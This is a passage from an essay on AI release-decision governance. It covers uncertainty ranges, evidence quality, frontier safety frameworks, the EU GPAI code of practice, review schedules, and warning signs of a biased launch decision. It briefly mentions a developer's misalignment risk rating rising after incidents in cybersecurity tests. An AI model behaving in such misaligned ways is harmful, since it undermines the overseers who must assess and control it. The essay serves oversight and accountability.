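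Ranges show the approvers how uncertain the company is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), for example, replaces a 40% chance that a model produces false information with a range of 25% to 50%. The lower end is the chance of two heads in two coin flips, and the upper end is the chance of heads in one flip.

The evidence behind each range matters as much as the range's width. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research was based mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. A board should know when it is relying on evidence like this, even if it decides to accept it.

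Published safety policies often leave gaps that a record like this would fill. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated Meta's go/no-go procedure a fairly good 75%, but recommended more detail on who makes the decisions and when.

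The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already covers much of what the record contains. Companies that sign it have to justify why a model's risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how they made the decision. It also describes an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk isn't responsible for research or products. That separation would help here because the head of product has an interest in the 10 units of benefit.

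Signatories generally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They must also update them when a serious incident or near miss, a change in the model, or better testing methods materially undermine the justification. Incidents can change an estimate even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's misalignment rating rose in August because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

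A review should also check whether the original decision was reasonable. Anthropic promises to do this, using what it has learned since, for some models it has deployed internally between risk reports. A developer could do the same for every release and compare its old ranges with what happened. If the rival's launches kept falling outside the range, the developer would know to widen it.

### Signs of a bad decision

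Some faults are visible in the record even to a reader who can't check the numbers:

- The company chose its baseline after seeing the answer, or switched baselines late without a very good explanation.
- The record describes the rival as reckless but cites no tests of its systems. This is most serious when the case for release depends on influence, where half a percentage point of extra danger can reverse a comparison.
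- The rival's behaviour is fixed when that favours release and flexible when that does. A company might argue that the rival will release whatever happens, and also that the rival will become more careless if the company waits. Both could be true, but each needs its own evidence.
- The analysis treats every danger as substitutable, including accidents.
- Restricted release is missing from the options. Full release looks much better when the only alternative is to earn nothing for three months.
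- The ranges have turned into single numbers by the time the board sees them, or every correction has moved the answer towards release.
- The launch date came first, and nobody can name a test result that would have changed it.
- A condition for holding back has come true, and the company has rewritten the condition. The old condition may really have been badly drafted, but people with no stake in the release should make that judgement.
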